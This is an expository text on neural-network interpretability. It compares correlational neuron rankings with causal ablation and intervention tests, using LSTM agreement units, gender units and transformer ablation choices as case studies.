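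The test also favours the difference in means, because this method ranks neurons by the bracketed quantity in the formula and so selects those that the intervention will move furthest. Of our invented neurons, A would move by $1.6\,\alpha_k$ and B by only $0.2\,\alpha_k$. Even if the model were very sensitive to B, this test could miss it. The method's advantage was also less clear in a second multilingual model, XLM-R, where the linear ranking did about as well. The Gaussian ranking came last in both models, so the evidence that it does poorly under intervention is firmer.

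English number, the attribute closest to the number agreement task, was hard to change with any ranking. The best score was 17% in multilingual BERT, 8% in XLM-R and 22% in a BERT trained only on English. These figures are weak evidence about how the models choose verbs, because reproducing a visible word is a different task from predicting a verb that agrees with its subject.

### What zeroing missed

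Antverg and Belinkov also tried setting the selected neurons to zero, which was the more common test. They give a direct comparison for Spanish gender at layer 2, using the 50 neurons with the largest difference in means:

| Intervention on 50 neurons | Wrong word | Right lemma, wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the other gender | 49% | 37% |
| Set to zero | 1% | 0% |

In most combinations, zeroing about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, left the error rate unchanged. Zeroing 600 to 700 caused many errors, but most of the model's outputs were then meaningless punctuation. In some combinations, zeroing from the bottom of a ranking even gave better results than zeroing from the top.

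The shift shows that the model does respond to the 50 neurons, although the zeroing result alone might suggest that they have nothing to do with gender. To see how both results can hold, suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score difference between the feminine and masculine forms when the word is feminine, and subtract 1 when it is masculine. For a feminine word the total is 10. If we zero five neurons, the total falls to 5 and the feminine form still scores higher. If we set the same five to their masculine value, the total is 0 and the model has no preference.

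Zeroing some neurons tests whether the model performs as well without them while everything else stays intact. If the error rate doesn't change, the neurons may be irrelevant, or other neurons may carry the same information. A null result is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a neuron, especially if the experiment only measures which word the model scores highest.

The gap between 49% and 1% may come partly from the size of the shift. In the example, moving the five neurons by eight times the difference between their means takes each from 1 to −15 and the total to −70. Antverg and Belinkov found that smaller multiples produced fewer errors of the right kind, while larger ones also produced more errors of other kinds. Because the two interventions differ in both direction and distance, we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap.

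### Written explanations of neurons

A verbal description of a neuron is also a claim about correlation if it is based on the texts that activate the neuron. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in the 1.5-billion-parameter transformer GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it and correlating the predictions with the actual activations.

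In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested these descriptions by observation and by intervention. For the observational test, they drew 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. A neuron with a correct description should activate on everything the description covers and on nothing else. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the words and phrases their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons. One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

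A wrong description could still get a high score because the score used only ten text samples, five chosen for their high activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The random samples will rarely contain "2001", so the mistake will rarely lower the score.

For the intervention, Huang and colleagues used tasks whose answer depends on the concept in the description. For example, the model should continue "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The actual tasks included converting units, comparing numbers, choosing a verb's tense and naming capitals. They ranked the neurons by their descriptions, replaced the activations of a growing share of them,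 and counted how often the answer changed as predicted.

The descriptions selected neurons little better than chance on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where they beat a random selection. A simple correlational ranking did much better than the descriptions on every task. It chose neurons with high activations on words that fit the concept and low activations on other words in the test inputs. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect. Correlation was therefore a useful guide when measured directly on the task's inputs, but it identified groups of hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

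### Evidence from 2026

Several preprints from 2026 compare the two kinds of ranking in newer models. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, looked for neurons in LLaMA2-7B that matter for one language in particular. An existing method, LAPE, selects neurons by how likely they are to activate on text in each language. CRANE instead starts from the model's output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the neurons that contributed to it. It then selects neurons whose contributions are concentrated in a few inputs of the target language. Le and Li set each method's neurons to zero, along with an equal number of random neurons, and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in the target language:

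| Target language | Unchanged | LAPE | CRANE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.79% | 45.76% | 34.83% | 42.49% |
| Chinese | 34.70% | 34.10% | 33.14% | 31.65% |
| Vietnamese | 37.22% | 38.33% | 22.33% | 36.00% |

Removing the neurons that LAPE chose did less damage than removing random ones in all three languages, and accuracy in Vietnamese rose slightly. Evidently, a neuron can activate mainly on Vietnamese text without the model needing it to answer questions in Vietnamese. The case for CRANE's own selection is less convincing. Removing its Chinese neurons also did less damage than removing random ones, and removing its Vietnamese neurons reduced accuracy in English to 35.17%, almost as low as removing its English neurons did. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. The model was not far above that to begin with, and the Vietnamese result is about at that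 level.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), also a preprint, tested rankings by removing the lowest-ranked neurons, which should do little harm if the ranking is good. In five models, removal did far less harm with rankings that traced the output back to the neurons than with rankings that did not. Ranking neurons by their mean activation gave almost the same order however much text went into the average, but removing the lowest-ranked neurons ruined the model's predictions, so a highly reproducible ranking can still be a poor guide to which neurons the model needs.

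A third preprint, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), studied features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a larger set of mostly inactive features. Among the ten features that responded most selectively to particular names, the correlation between selectivity and the effect of ablation was −0.56. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active on its own name as on others, but ablating it had one of the smallest effects, while ablating features with ratios between 9 and 19 had the largest. With only ten features, this correlation isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level ($p \approx 0.09$), so it is better evidence against a strong positive relationship than for a negative one.

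### When correlation did predict an effect

Some correlational rankings have done well at finding neurons that matter. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained 18 LSTM models, most of them to translate from English into another language. They reasoned that separately trained models would all learn whatever the task requires, so they ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model, without using grammatical labels. They then zeroed neurons in the encoder, which reads the English sentence, before the decoder wrote the translation.

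In an English–Spanish translation model, zeroing the top-ranked 50 of 500 neurons lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points out of 100, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference. The ranking clearly predicted which neurons mattered for translation, and zeroing was sensitive enough to show it. This doesn't show that these neurons matter for grammar, because many of the top ones tracked a word's identity or its position in the sentence.

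Bau and colleagues also found the neurons that best predicted the tense, number or gender of the translated word, then set them to values typical of the opposite feature. By changing a single neuron, they turned 67% of past-tense verbs into the present and 49% of present-tense verbs into the past. In another 42% of the present-tense cases, the translation lost its tense. With five neurons for each feature, they changed number 37% of the time and gender 21% of the time, and using more neurons did not help. For "The interested parties", a small change turned the plural "Las partes interesadas" into the singular "La parte interesada". A larger one gave "Gran útil", which is singular but makes no sense.

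These results are good evidence that a neuron that predicts tense can also control it. They don't show whether better predictors have larger effects, because the success rates cover only the top-ranked neurons. To find out, we would need to run the same test on neurons that predict tense less well.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), a preprint, did include such a control. It ranked neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by a statistic of their recorded values, again without grammatical labels, and prevented the top 1% in each layer from taking negative values before the nonlinear function. This harmed the model's general predictions, and it took at least ten times as many neurons from the other end of the ranking to cause the same harm. Even then, intervening on the selected neurons did more damage on a grammar benchmark than intervening on the larger control group. The statistic therefore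 helped find neurons that matter for grammar, although it does not identify which grammatical feature each one carries.

### How far the rankings overlap

The two kinds of ranking overlap more than chance would predict, but often disagree about individual neurons. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, shifting the top neurons in any of the three rankings changed more words than shifting random neurons, and shifting the bottom neurons had no effect. In every combination, all three correlational rankings also had more of their top 100 neurons in common than the 1.7 expected by chance.

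*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, a 2026 preprint by Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, compares the top neuron from a causal ranking with the top neuron from a correlational one. The five models tested had to copy a domain name or an IP address from a short record in the prompt. Kadir and colleagues first used ablation to narrow the search to between one and nine attention heads per model, then ranked the coordinates of those heads' outputs, which they call neurons. The causal ranking was based on how far the log probability of the correct answer fell when they set a coordinate to zero. The correlational ranking was based on information gain, which is how much a coordinate's value reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt asked for network information or was an ordinary arithmetic question.

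| Model | Heads searched | Top neuron in the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | Same neuron |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Same head, different neuron |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | Different heads |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | Same head, different neuron |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | Same head, different neuron |

The top-ranked neuron was the same in both rankings for one of the five models. In three others, the rankings matched only on the head, and for Qwen3-8B that match was guaranteed because there was only one head to choose from. Each result comes from a single run. The rankings also measure somewhat different things, since the arithmetic prompts contained no record. A neuron that only detects a record would have a high information gain even if it played no part in copying the answer.

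The neurons that mattered most usually correlated with the task. In four of the five models, the top neuron in the causal ranking separated network questions from other prompts with an AUC of at least 0.969, compared with averages of about 0.68 to 0.75 for random neurons in the same head. In the fifth, Qwen3-8B, the top neuron's AUC was 0.665, about the same as for a random neuron. But on records from another source, with trivia questions for comparison, the AUC of the same neurons fell below 0.5 in three of the five models.

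Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the causal rankings. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), another preprint, ablated neurons and measured the effect on reasoning separately on two halves of the same data. For single neurons, the rank correlation between the two halves was 0.059, so the second half barely reproduced the order from the first. The correlation rose to 0.367 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.781 for groups of 100.

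This limits how well any other ranking can agree with the causal one. If the errors in the two halves are independent and $r$ is the correlation between them, even a ranking by the neurons' true importance would be expected to correlate with the measured ranking at only about

$$\rho_{\max} \approx \sqrt{r}$$

The limit is 0.24 for single neurons and 0.88 for groups of 100. It should be higher for a behaviour that depends strongly on a few neurons, because large effects are easier to measure reliably. But researchers who find little overlap between their correlational and causal rankings can attribute this to the difference between encoding and use only if they have first shown that the causal ranking is reproducible.

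## What did ablating single units show about agreement in a recurrent model?

In the best-known ablation study of agreement, Lakretz and colleagues (2019) set each neuron of an LSTM to zero in turn and looked for the ones whose loss damaged agreement. They examined what those neurons encoded only afterwards, rather than starting from a list of neurons that correlated with number.

Gulordava and colleagues had trained the model to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. Units 1 to 650 form its first layer and units 651 to 1,300 its second. Only the second layer connects directly to the output.

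### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz and colleagues wrote seven sentence templates, from "the boy greets" to "the boy near the car kindly greets", and filled them from short lists of words. Varying the number of each common noun before the verb gave 18 conditions, with 600 sentences in each. Two units stood out, 776 and 988. They were the only ones whose ablation consistently brought accuracy to around 50% on the hardest sentences. In this selection of the results, a dash marks a fall of less than 10%:

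| Sentences | Unchanged | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | – | 82.0% |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
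| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Lakretz and colleagues called unit 776 the plural unit and unit 988 the singular unit because each mattered only for subjects of that number. Ablating them damaged agreement even without an interfering noun. Three words between the subject and verb, such as "openly and deliberately", were enough, but one or two adverbs were not.

Every sentence in the 48.0% row has a plural subject, so a score near 50% does not necessarily mean the model was guessing. A model that ignored the subject would score 100% if it always preferred "greet" and 0% if it always preferred "greets". Damage limited to plural subjects also doesn't show that unit 776 carries information about number. Setting the invented neuron K to zero did one-sided damage too, even though K had the same activation on every sentence. To rule out the possibility that 776 is like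 K, we need to know how its activity changes with the subject.

The last row shows how much the choice of test sentences matters. On a mixed set, the overall fall in accuracy is an average over sentence types,

$$\text{overall fall} = \sum_s p_s\, d_s$$

where $p_s$ is the share of sentences of type $s$ and $d_s$ is the fall on that type. If sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" made up 5% of the set, the fall of 33 points from ablating 988 would contribute only 1.65 points overall. Ablating 776 also cost 20.7 points when both nouns were plural, so it harmed a wider range of sentences. Lakretz and colleagues don't break the natural set down by type, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits their controlled results.

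A default towards the singular would explain why unit 776 matters more widely. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) traced the contributions of different parts of the input through an LSTM and found that the model's weights encoded the singular as a default. Number information from the words themselves mattered mainly for plurals. The model can therefore still rely on the default for a singular subject when unit 988 is ablated, unless a plural noun interferes, but the default doesn't help with a plural subject when unit 776 is ablated.

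The ablation results favour a singular default, because if the model defaulted to the plural, ablating unit 776 should have done little harm when both nouns were plural. Lakretz and colleagues had suggested a plural default. The plural form of an English verb is also its infinitive and so occurs more often, which could explain why the intact model did worse on "the boy near the cars" than on "the boys near the car".

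### How a unit stores number past another noun

Lakretz and colleagues next recorded the gates and cell states of the two units. As before, a unit's new cell state is $f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{C}_t$ and its hidden state is $o_t \tanh(C_t)$. To carry the subject's number past "cars", the gates have to behave differently at different words. Here are invented values for a unit like 988 reading "the boy near the cars", where the cell holds 0.3 from earlier text when "boy" arrives:

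| Word | Forget gate $f$ | Input gate $i$ | Candidate $\tilde{C}$ | New cell state $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.03 − 0.81 = −0.78 |
| near | 1 | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.78 − 0.36 = −1.14 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.14 |
| cars | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 | −1.08 + 0.05 ≈ −1.04 |

At "boy", the low forget gate clears the old content and the high input gate writes a negative number to the cell. At "cars", the candidate is strongly positive, but the input gate is almost closed, so very little of the candidate enters the cell. If the output gate then opens to 0.9, the hidden state before the verb is $0.9 \times \tanh(-1.04) \approx -0.70$. If the subject were "boys" instead, the input gate would stay closed and the cell would remain near zero.

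The recorded averages followed this pattern, including the input gate that stays partly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay in closing the gate helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number. This delay may also explain the size of the stored value. Unit 988's recorded cell state was below −1 just before the verb. A single write into an empty cell cannot produce a value that low, because the input gate is less than 1 and the candidate is greater than −1. Unit 776 also went negative, but after plural subjects.

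The output weights confirm this reading without any intervention. As in a transformer, a second-layer unit's direct contribution to the logit difference is its hidden state times the difference between its output weights to "greets" and "greet". Unit 988's hidden state is negative after a singular subject, so its weights to singular verbs should also be negative. With invented weights of −1 for "greets" and +1 for "greet", the contribution is $-0.70 \times (-2) = +1.4$, which favours the correct verb. In the real model, both units' weights to singular verbs were clearly separated from their weights to plural verbs, and the signs were as expected. The weights of two arbitrarily chosen units, 651 and 1300, showed no such separation. The recorded activity, the output weights and the ablations therefore all support the same explanation. The recorded activity alone would have ruled out a constant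 neuron like K.

If 988 stays near zero after plural subjects, as in this account, setting it to zero in "the boys near the car" hardly changes it, while setting it to zero in "the boy near the cars" gives it roughly the value it would have had after "boys". The lack of damage for plural subjects therefore doesn't show that the model ignores 988 there. One could test this by setting 988 to −0.70 after a plural subject and checking whether "greets" becomes more probable, but the 2019 experiments used only zero.

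Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) raised a similar objection in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. They studied the same model and sentences with a gradient method. For the subject "boy", they started from a number-neutral vector halfway between the vectors for "boy" and "boys" and moved it gradually to "boy". They then divided the resulting change in the logit difference among all the paths through the network's gates. One path consistently received the largest positive share. It ran through the candidates and cell states of both layers and stayed in the second layer's cell state until the verb. The same two units, 776 and 988, had the most influence within this path.

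In this analysis, however, both units were influential for singular and plural subjects, and even in "the boy greets". That conflicts with the labels from 2019, but not necessarily with the ablation results. The gradient method estimates how much a unit contributes in the intact model, whereas ablation tests whether the model still gets the answer right without that unit. In "the boy greets", unit 988 may add to the score for "greets" even if the other units would have been enough. The names "singular unit" and "long-range unit" fairly describe where zeroing the units does damage, but are less reliable as descriptions of everything they do.

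### The units that single ablation missed

Ablating a single unit never impaired agreement in "the boy greets" or in sentences with one or two adverbs before the verb. The model chose the correct verb at least 99.3% of the time on these, so it must have gotten the subject's number from somewhere other than the ablated unit.

Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict whether the subject was singular or plural from all units except 776 and 988, at the moment the model processed the subject. They then tested the classifier on later words, in sentences where the two nouns differed in number. It worked well up to the word before the second noun. At the second noun, its AUC fell towards zero because the remaining units switched to that noun's number. The ten last-noun neurons from the first section, which Lakretz and colleagues call short-range units, are all in the second layer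 and have separate groups of output weights for singular and plural verbs.

Zeroing all ten units together did damage agreement in the easy sentences. Lakretz and colleagues also zeroed 1,000 random sets of ten units, and fewer than 1% of those sets did as much damage. The same was true when they added units 776 and 988 to the ten and compared the result with random sets of twelve. The paper reports only the significance level, not the accuracies, so we know the damage was unusual for a set of that size but not how large it was.

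When there is no interfering noun, all ten units push the verb scores the same way, so the others can make up for the loss of one, as in the earlier example with gender. A researcher who relied on the single-unit results would have concluded that simple agreement doesn't depend on any particular units, when it does depend on a group of them.

The short-range units, which track the number of the last noun, may also explain why the intact model makes mistakes. Lakretz and colleagues informally observed that units 776 and 988 almost always held the correct number even when the model chose the wrong verb. The short-range units may have outweighed them. The paper left the interaction between the two groups of units for later work.

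### A unit that may control the gates

The gates of units 776 and 988 need a signal for when to close, so Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure. As a proxy for structure, they used syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at a given word. In one of their examples, "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Depth tends to increase with position in the sentence, so they sampled 4,033 words to remove this relationship. A regression on all the units' hidden states then predicted depth well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 on held-out sentences.

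They called the units with exceptionally large regression weights syntax units. Because such weights are hard to interpret when units carry overlapping information, they also ablated the syntax units as a group. This did significantly more damage than ablating random sets of the same size (1,000 sets) on the natural sentences and on three of the four conditions whose two nouns differed in number. The fourth, "the boys near the car greet", narrowly missed the usual significance threshold ($p = 0.052$).

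One member of the group, unit 1150, had an easily recognisable pattern. Its cell state rose from the subject to the verb and dropped sharply afterwards, even when a relative clause put another verb in between. It also had unusually strong connections to the two number units:

| Connection from unit 1150 | To unit 776 | To unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | +8.1 | +11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

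These are z-scores, the number of standard deviations by which a connection differs from the average incoming one. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which preserves the stored number. When it turns negative after the verb, it pushes the gates the other way, and the number units can store a new subject's number.

This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for 776 and 988. The group ablation doesn't tell us which syntax units caused the damage, and the connection weights show how 1150 could affect the gates but not how much the gates depend on it. Lakretz and colleagues ablated every unit individually but report no separate result for 1150. Only 776 and 988 consistently brought accuracy to around 50%, so we can infer that losing 1150 was less harmful. Other units may help keep the gates closed.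 A direct test would be to set 1150 to zero, leave the other units intact, and check whether the input gates of 776 and 988 open at the interfering noun.

### Where and when to intervene in an LSTM

Ablating a unit in a recurrent network involves choices that don't arise in a network without a memory, such as whether to replace the cell state $C$ or the hidden state $h$. Lakretz and colleagues write only that they fixed a unit's activation to zero. If they did so at every word, the choice makes no difference to the output. Setting $C$ to zero also makes $h$ zero, because $\tanh(0) = 0$. Setting only $h$ to zero may leave a value in $C$, but that value can't affect the output because the rest of the network receives the unit's content only through $h$.

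At a single word, the choice matters a great deal. Take the invented unit at "near", where $C$ is −1.14. If we set only $h$ to zero there, the cell keeps its content and the hidden state before the verb is still about −0.70, apart from any changes that reach the unit's gates. If we set $C$ to zero, the number is gone. With the same gates as before, the cell picks up only about 0.05 from "cars", and the hidden state before the verb is about 0.04. A researcher who intervened on $h$ alone could wrongly conclude that the unit doesn't carry number at "near". (GRUs, another type of recurrent network, merge the two states into one, so the problem doesn't arise for them.)

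The next choice is when to intervene. Zeroing a unit at every word shows that the model needs it somewhere in the sentence, but not where. Lu and colleagues intervened at single words instead. They fixed the candidates $\tilde{C}$ in both layers at their average values, because setting gates to zero would stop them from working: a forget gate at zero, for example, erases the memory. Over the four kinds of sentence with "near the car" or "near the cars", accuracy changed as follows:

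| Candidates fixed at their averages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| At the subject | 51% |
| At the second noun | 93% |

Accuracy without the intervention is lower than the average of about 94% that Lakretz and colleagues found for these sentences, so the figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable. In this experiment, the subject's number enters through the candidates at the subject. Blocking what enters at the second noun raised accuracy from 74% to 94% for "the boy near the cars" and from 80% to 92% for "the boys near the car".

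Ozaki, Bhatt and Dillon (2025), in *A LSTM language model learns Hindi-Urdu case-agreement interactions*, tested how long a recurrent model keeps grammatical information by altering that information at different points in a sentence. In Hindi-Urdu, a case marker on the subject determines whether the verb can agree with it. They reversed the information about this marker in the hidden layer by changing a combination of units, rather than a single one, and then let the model continue. When neither noun had a marker, making this change right after the subject reversed the model's preferred agreement. Making it after the object still had an effect, but a smaller one, which suggests that the model had not settled the agreement as soon as it read the subject. Ozaki and colleagues caution that they did not compare these effects with those of random changes to the same layer.

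Ablating unit 776 at one word also changes how other units behave at later words, because the hidden states at each word help set every gate at the next. Lakretz and colleagues found positive connections from 776 to both gates of 988. Unit 776 is negative after a plural subject, so it normally lowers those gates and keeps 988 from storing anything. When we set 776 to zero in "the boys near the car", it no longer lowers the gates, and 988 may store the singular number of "car". Part of the fall from 92.0% to 48.0% could therefore come from 988 adding to the score for the wrong verb, rather than from losing 776's own contribution. Ablating 776 while holding 988 at its values from the intact run would separate the two effects.

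### Does the pattern replicate?

Lakretz and colleagues state in a footnote that their key findings held when the same model was trained from different random starting points and with different settings, but they give no numbers. A proper test came a year later in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), which studied 20 LSTMs trained on Italian Wikipedia, an existing one and 19 that differed from it only in their random starting values.

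In every model, ablating at least one unit clearly reduced agreement accuracy across an interfering noun. But no single ablation lowered accuracy to 50%, although one had in English. In the existing Italian model, ablating the most important unit, 815, lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects before a singular noun, but only from 98% to 95% for singular subjects before a plural noun. Lakretz and colleagues therefore ranked the units by their individual effects and ablated the top ones together. For plural subjects, average accuracy across the models fell to 50% after two units were ablated, and every model reached that level after at most three.

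With more units removed, average accuracy on plural subjects fell to about 10%. The models were choosing the singular verb in most sentences rather than picking between the two forms at random. All 20 defaulted to the singular, which agrees with the analysis of the English model in *Analysing Neural Language Models*.

The storage mechanism replicated better than the division of labour. In 19 of the 20 models, the gates of the top unit opened at the subject and protected the stored value until the verb. In seven of those models, the top unit (unit 815, for example) held a positive value for one grammatical number and a negative value for the other, instead of staying near zero for one of them. Zero lies between the singular and plural values of such a unit, so setting it to zero comes closer to removing information than it does for unit 988.

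The Italian study also used the mechanism to predict an error. If only a few units can carry number past another noun, the model should fail when it has to carry two numbers at once. In "the son that the girls next to the father love avoids", it must carry the number of "son" until "avoids" and the number of "girls" until "love". When the two subjects differed in number, the model usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, so its accuracy on that verb was below 50%. It did better on the outer verb, although that verb is farther from its subject. This is good support for the account because these sentences were not used to find the units.

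Labels such as "subject-number unit" can still be too simple. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained LSTMs on an artificial language with several subjects and verbs nested inside one another. In one model, zeroing a single unit brought accuracy close to 50% or below for verbs at several levels of nesting. The unit encoded the grammatical number of several nouns, distinguishing singular from plural for different nouns at different moments before the verbs. No single ablation in this model lowered accuracy as much on the innermost verb, much as none had harmed accuracy on the short English sentences.

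Researchers also searched for units involved in grammatical gender. In the 20 Italian models, ablating the top three units reduced average accuracy on adjectives to between 52% and 56% when the two nouns differed in gender. For French, *Do LSTMs See Gender?* (2022) had shown that LSTMs maintain gender agreement as more gender-neutral words separate the noun from the word that must agree with it. To find the units responsible, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, trained eight models on French Wikipedia and zeroed each unit in turn. They tested adjectives and past participles, as in "la robe est bleue" (the dress is blue) and "la robe est tombée" (the dress fell).

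Sukumaran and colleagues again found only a few critical units. Their table lists one to three per model, although the abstract says one to five. Ablation reduced accuracy by more than 40% in some constructions with an interfering noun of the other gender. In the model they describe in detail, unit 1098 mattered for gender in general and unit 870 for the gender of plural nouns. Accuracy fell far more for feminine agreement than for masculine, which suggests a masculine default similar to the singular default for number. The Italian models had shown no such default for gender, so it may depend on the language or the test.

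The French study also provides some of the evidence that was missing for unit 1150. Zeroing a single unit, 958, damaged agreement across interfering nouns and longer distances, and its activity appeared to follow sentence structure rather than gender. Removing one structure-tracking unit can therefore be enough to damage agreement. But the table lists such a unit for at most two of the eight models. The study also doesn't trace connections from 958 to the gates of the gender units, so it doesn't establish the control mechanism that Lakretz and colleagues proposed.

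The replications cover English, Italian and French, two grammatical features and many random starting points. Network size varies much less, since the English, Italian and French models all have two layers of 650 LSTM units. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the gates may lead a network to store grammatical number in a few units, because each gate acts directly on a single cell. If so, we have less reason to expect equally important single units in a transformer, which has no such gated memory.

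## How is a neuron ablated in a transformer, and what should replace its value?

A transformer neuron has no memory cell, so ablating one involves different choices from ablating an LSTM unit. Neuron $j$ has a separate activation $h_{j,t}$ at each token position $t$, and affects the rest of the model only through its own term, $h_{j,t}\, v_j$, in the sum that makes up the MLP's output $m_t$. To ablate the neuron, we replace $h_{j,t}$ with a value $c$ and leave the other terms alone:

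$$m_t' = m_t + (c - h_{j,t})\, v_j$$

If the replacement value $c$ is 0, the neuron's term disappears, and if $c$ is another constant, the term is the same for every input. Either way, ablation shifts the residual stream along the neuron's output vector $v_j$, in proportion to the difference between the old and new activations. The other neurons in the layer keep their values because their input is the residual stream before the MLP adds to it. Activations in later layers may change.

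### Choosing the token positions

After "the boy near the cars", a left-to-right model predicts the verb from the residual stream at "cars". A neuron's output at "boy" can reach that prediction only if an attention block in a later layer carries it forward. Ablating a last-layer neuron at "boy" therefore can't affect the predicted verb, however well the neuron's activation there separates "boy" from "boys".

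As with LSTM units, ablating a neuron at every position can't show where in the sentence the model needs it. Ablating it at a single position has a narrower effect in a transformer than in an LSTM. Setting an LSTM cell to zero at "near" erased the number it had stored at "boy", but ablating a transformer neuron at "near" doesn't remove what that neuron added at "boy".

The mean also depends on which positions we average over. Suppose a neuron averages 5 on nouns and 0 on other words, so that its average over the five words of "the boy near the cars" is 2. Replacing its activation with 2 everywhere would remove the difference between nouns and other words as well as any difference between singular and plural. If the sentences share a template, we can compute a separate mean for each slot. Replacing the activation at the subject with the mean over subjects then removes only the differences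 between subjects.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Researchers use several values for $c$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared the common ones and added a new one, optimal ablation. In the table, $x$ is the current input and $x'$ is an input drawn at random from the same set:

| Ablation | Replacement $c$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
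| Zero | $0$ | What does the model do if the neuron adds nothing? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[h_j(x')]$ | What does it do if the neuron always adds its average amount? |
| Resample | $h_j(x')$ | What does it do if the neuron's value comes from an unrelated input? |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_x[\mathcal{L}(a, x)]$ | How well can it do with a constant in the neuron's place? |

The loss $\mathcal{L}(a, x)$ measures how far the model's output on $x$ moves from its normal output when we hold the neuron at $a$. Because $a^*$ has no closed-form solution, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the value by gradient descent. None of the four replacements depends on the current input. Adding random noise to an activation preserves part of the original value, so the result still depends on the input.

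Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 after singular subjects and 4 after plural ones, in a dataset with equal numbers of each, so its mean is 3.5. Setting the neuron to zero lowers its activation by 3 or 4, and most of that is a constant unrelated to the subject's grammatical number. Setting it to the mean changes its activation by only 0.5, up for singular subjects and down for plural ones, which removes only the variation that depends on grammatical number.

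The constant matters if other parts of the model have adapted to it during training. Suppose the logit difference is

$$\mathrm{LD} = 7 - 2h_j$$

On average the neuron lowers the difference by 7, and the rest of the model adds 7 to balance it. The difference is normally 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, so the model chooses correctly. The last column below gives the average KL divergence between the normal and the ablated probabilities of the two verb forms, which is 0 if they are identical:

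| Replacement | LD, singular subject | LD, plural subject | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Zero | 7 | 7 | 2.92 |
| Mean (3.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Resample | 1 or −1 | −1 or 1 | 0.23 |

When the neuron is set to its mean, the model has no preference, as we would expect if it had lost the information about the subject's number. When the neuron is set to zero, the model strongly prefers "greets" in every sentence, so accuracy stays at 100% for singular subjects and falls to 0% for plural ones. Zeroing the invented neuron K caused similar one-sided damage. Resampling has no effect when the random input's subject has the same number as the current one, but makes the model choose the wrong verb when the numbers differ. The optimal constant is also 3.5, because the two kinds of sentence are equally common and their logit differences are symmetric.

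Zero can be a better replacement than the mean for a neuron that is usually silent, because zero is a value the neuron often takes and the mean may be one it never takes. Suppose a neuron is at 0 on 90% of inputs and at 10 on the rest, and a later neuron responds fully to any value above 0.5. The mean is 1, so mean ablation triggers that response on the 90% of inputs where it would normally be absent. Zero ablation changes the response only on the other 10%, and resampling changes it 18% of the time.

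### The argument for the optimal constant

Li and Janson want to know the best performance a model could achieve without a given component. They argue that an ablation can do harm by deleting information that the model needs or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. In our example, resampling spoofs the model when it gives the neuron the plural value of 4 on a singular sentence. Zeroing spoofs the model by supplying a value that the neuron never takes.

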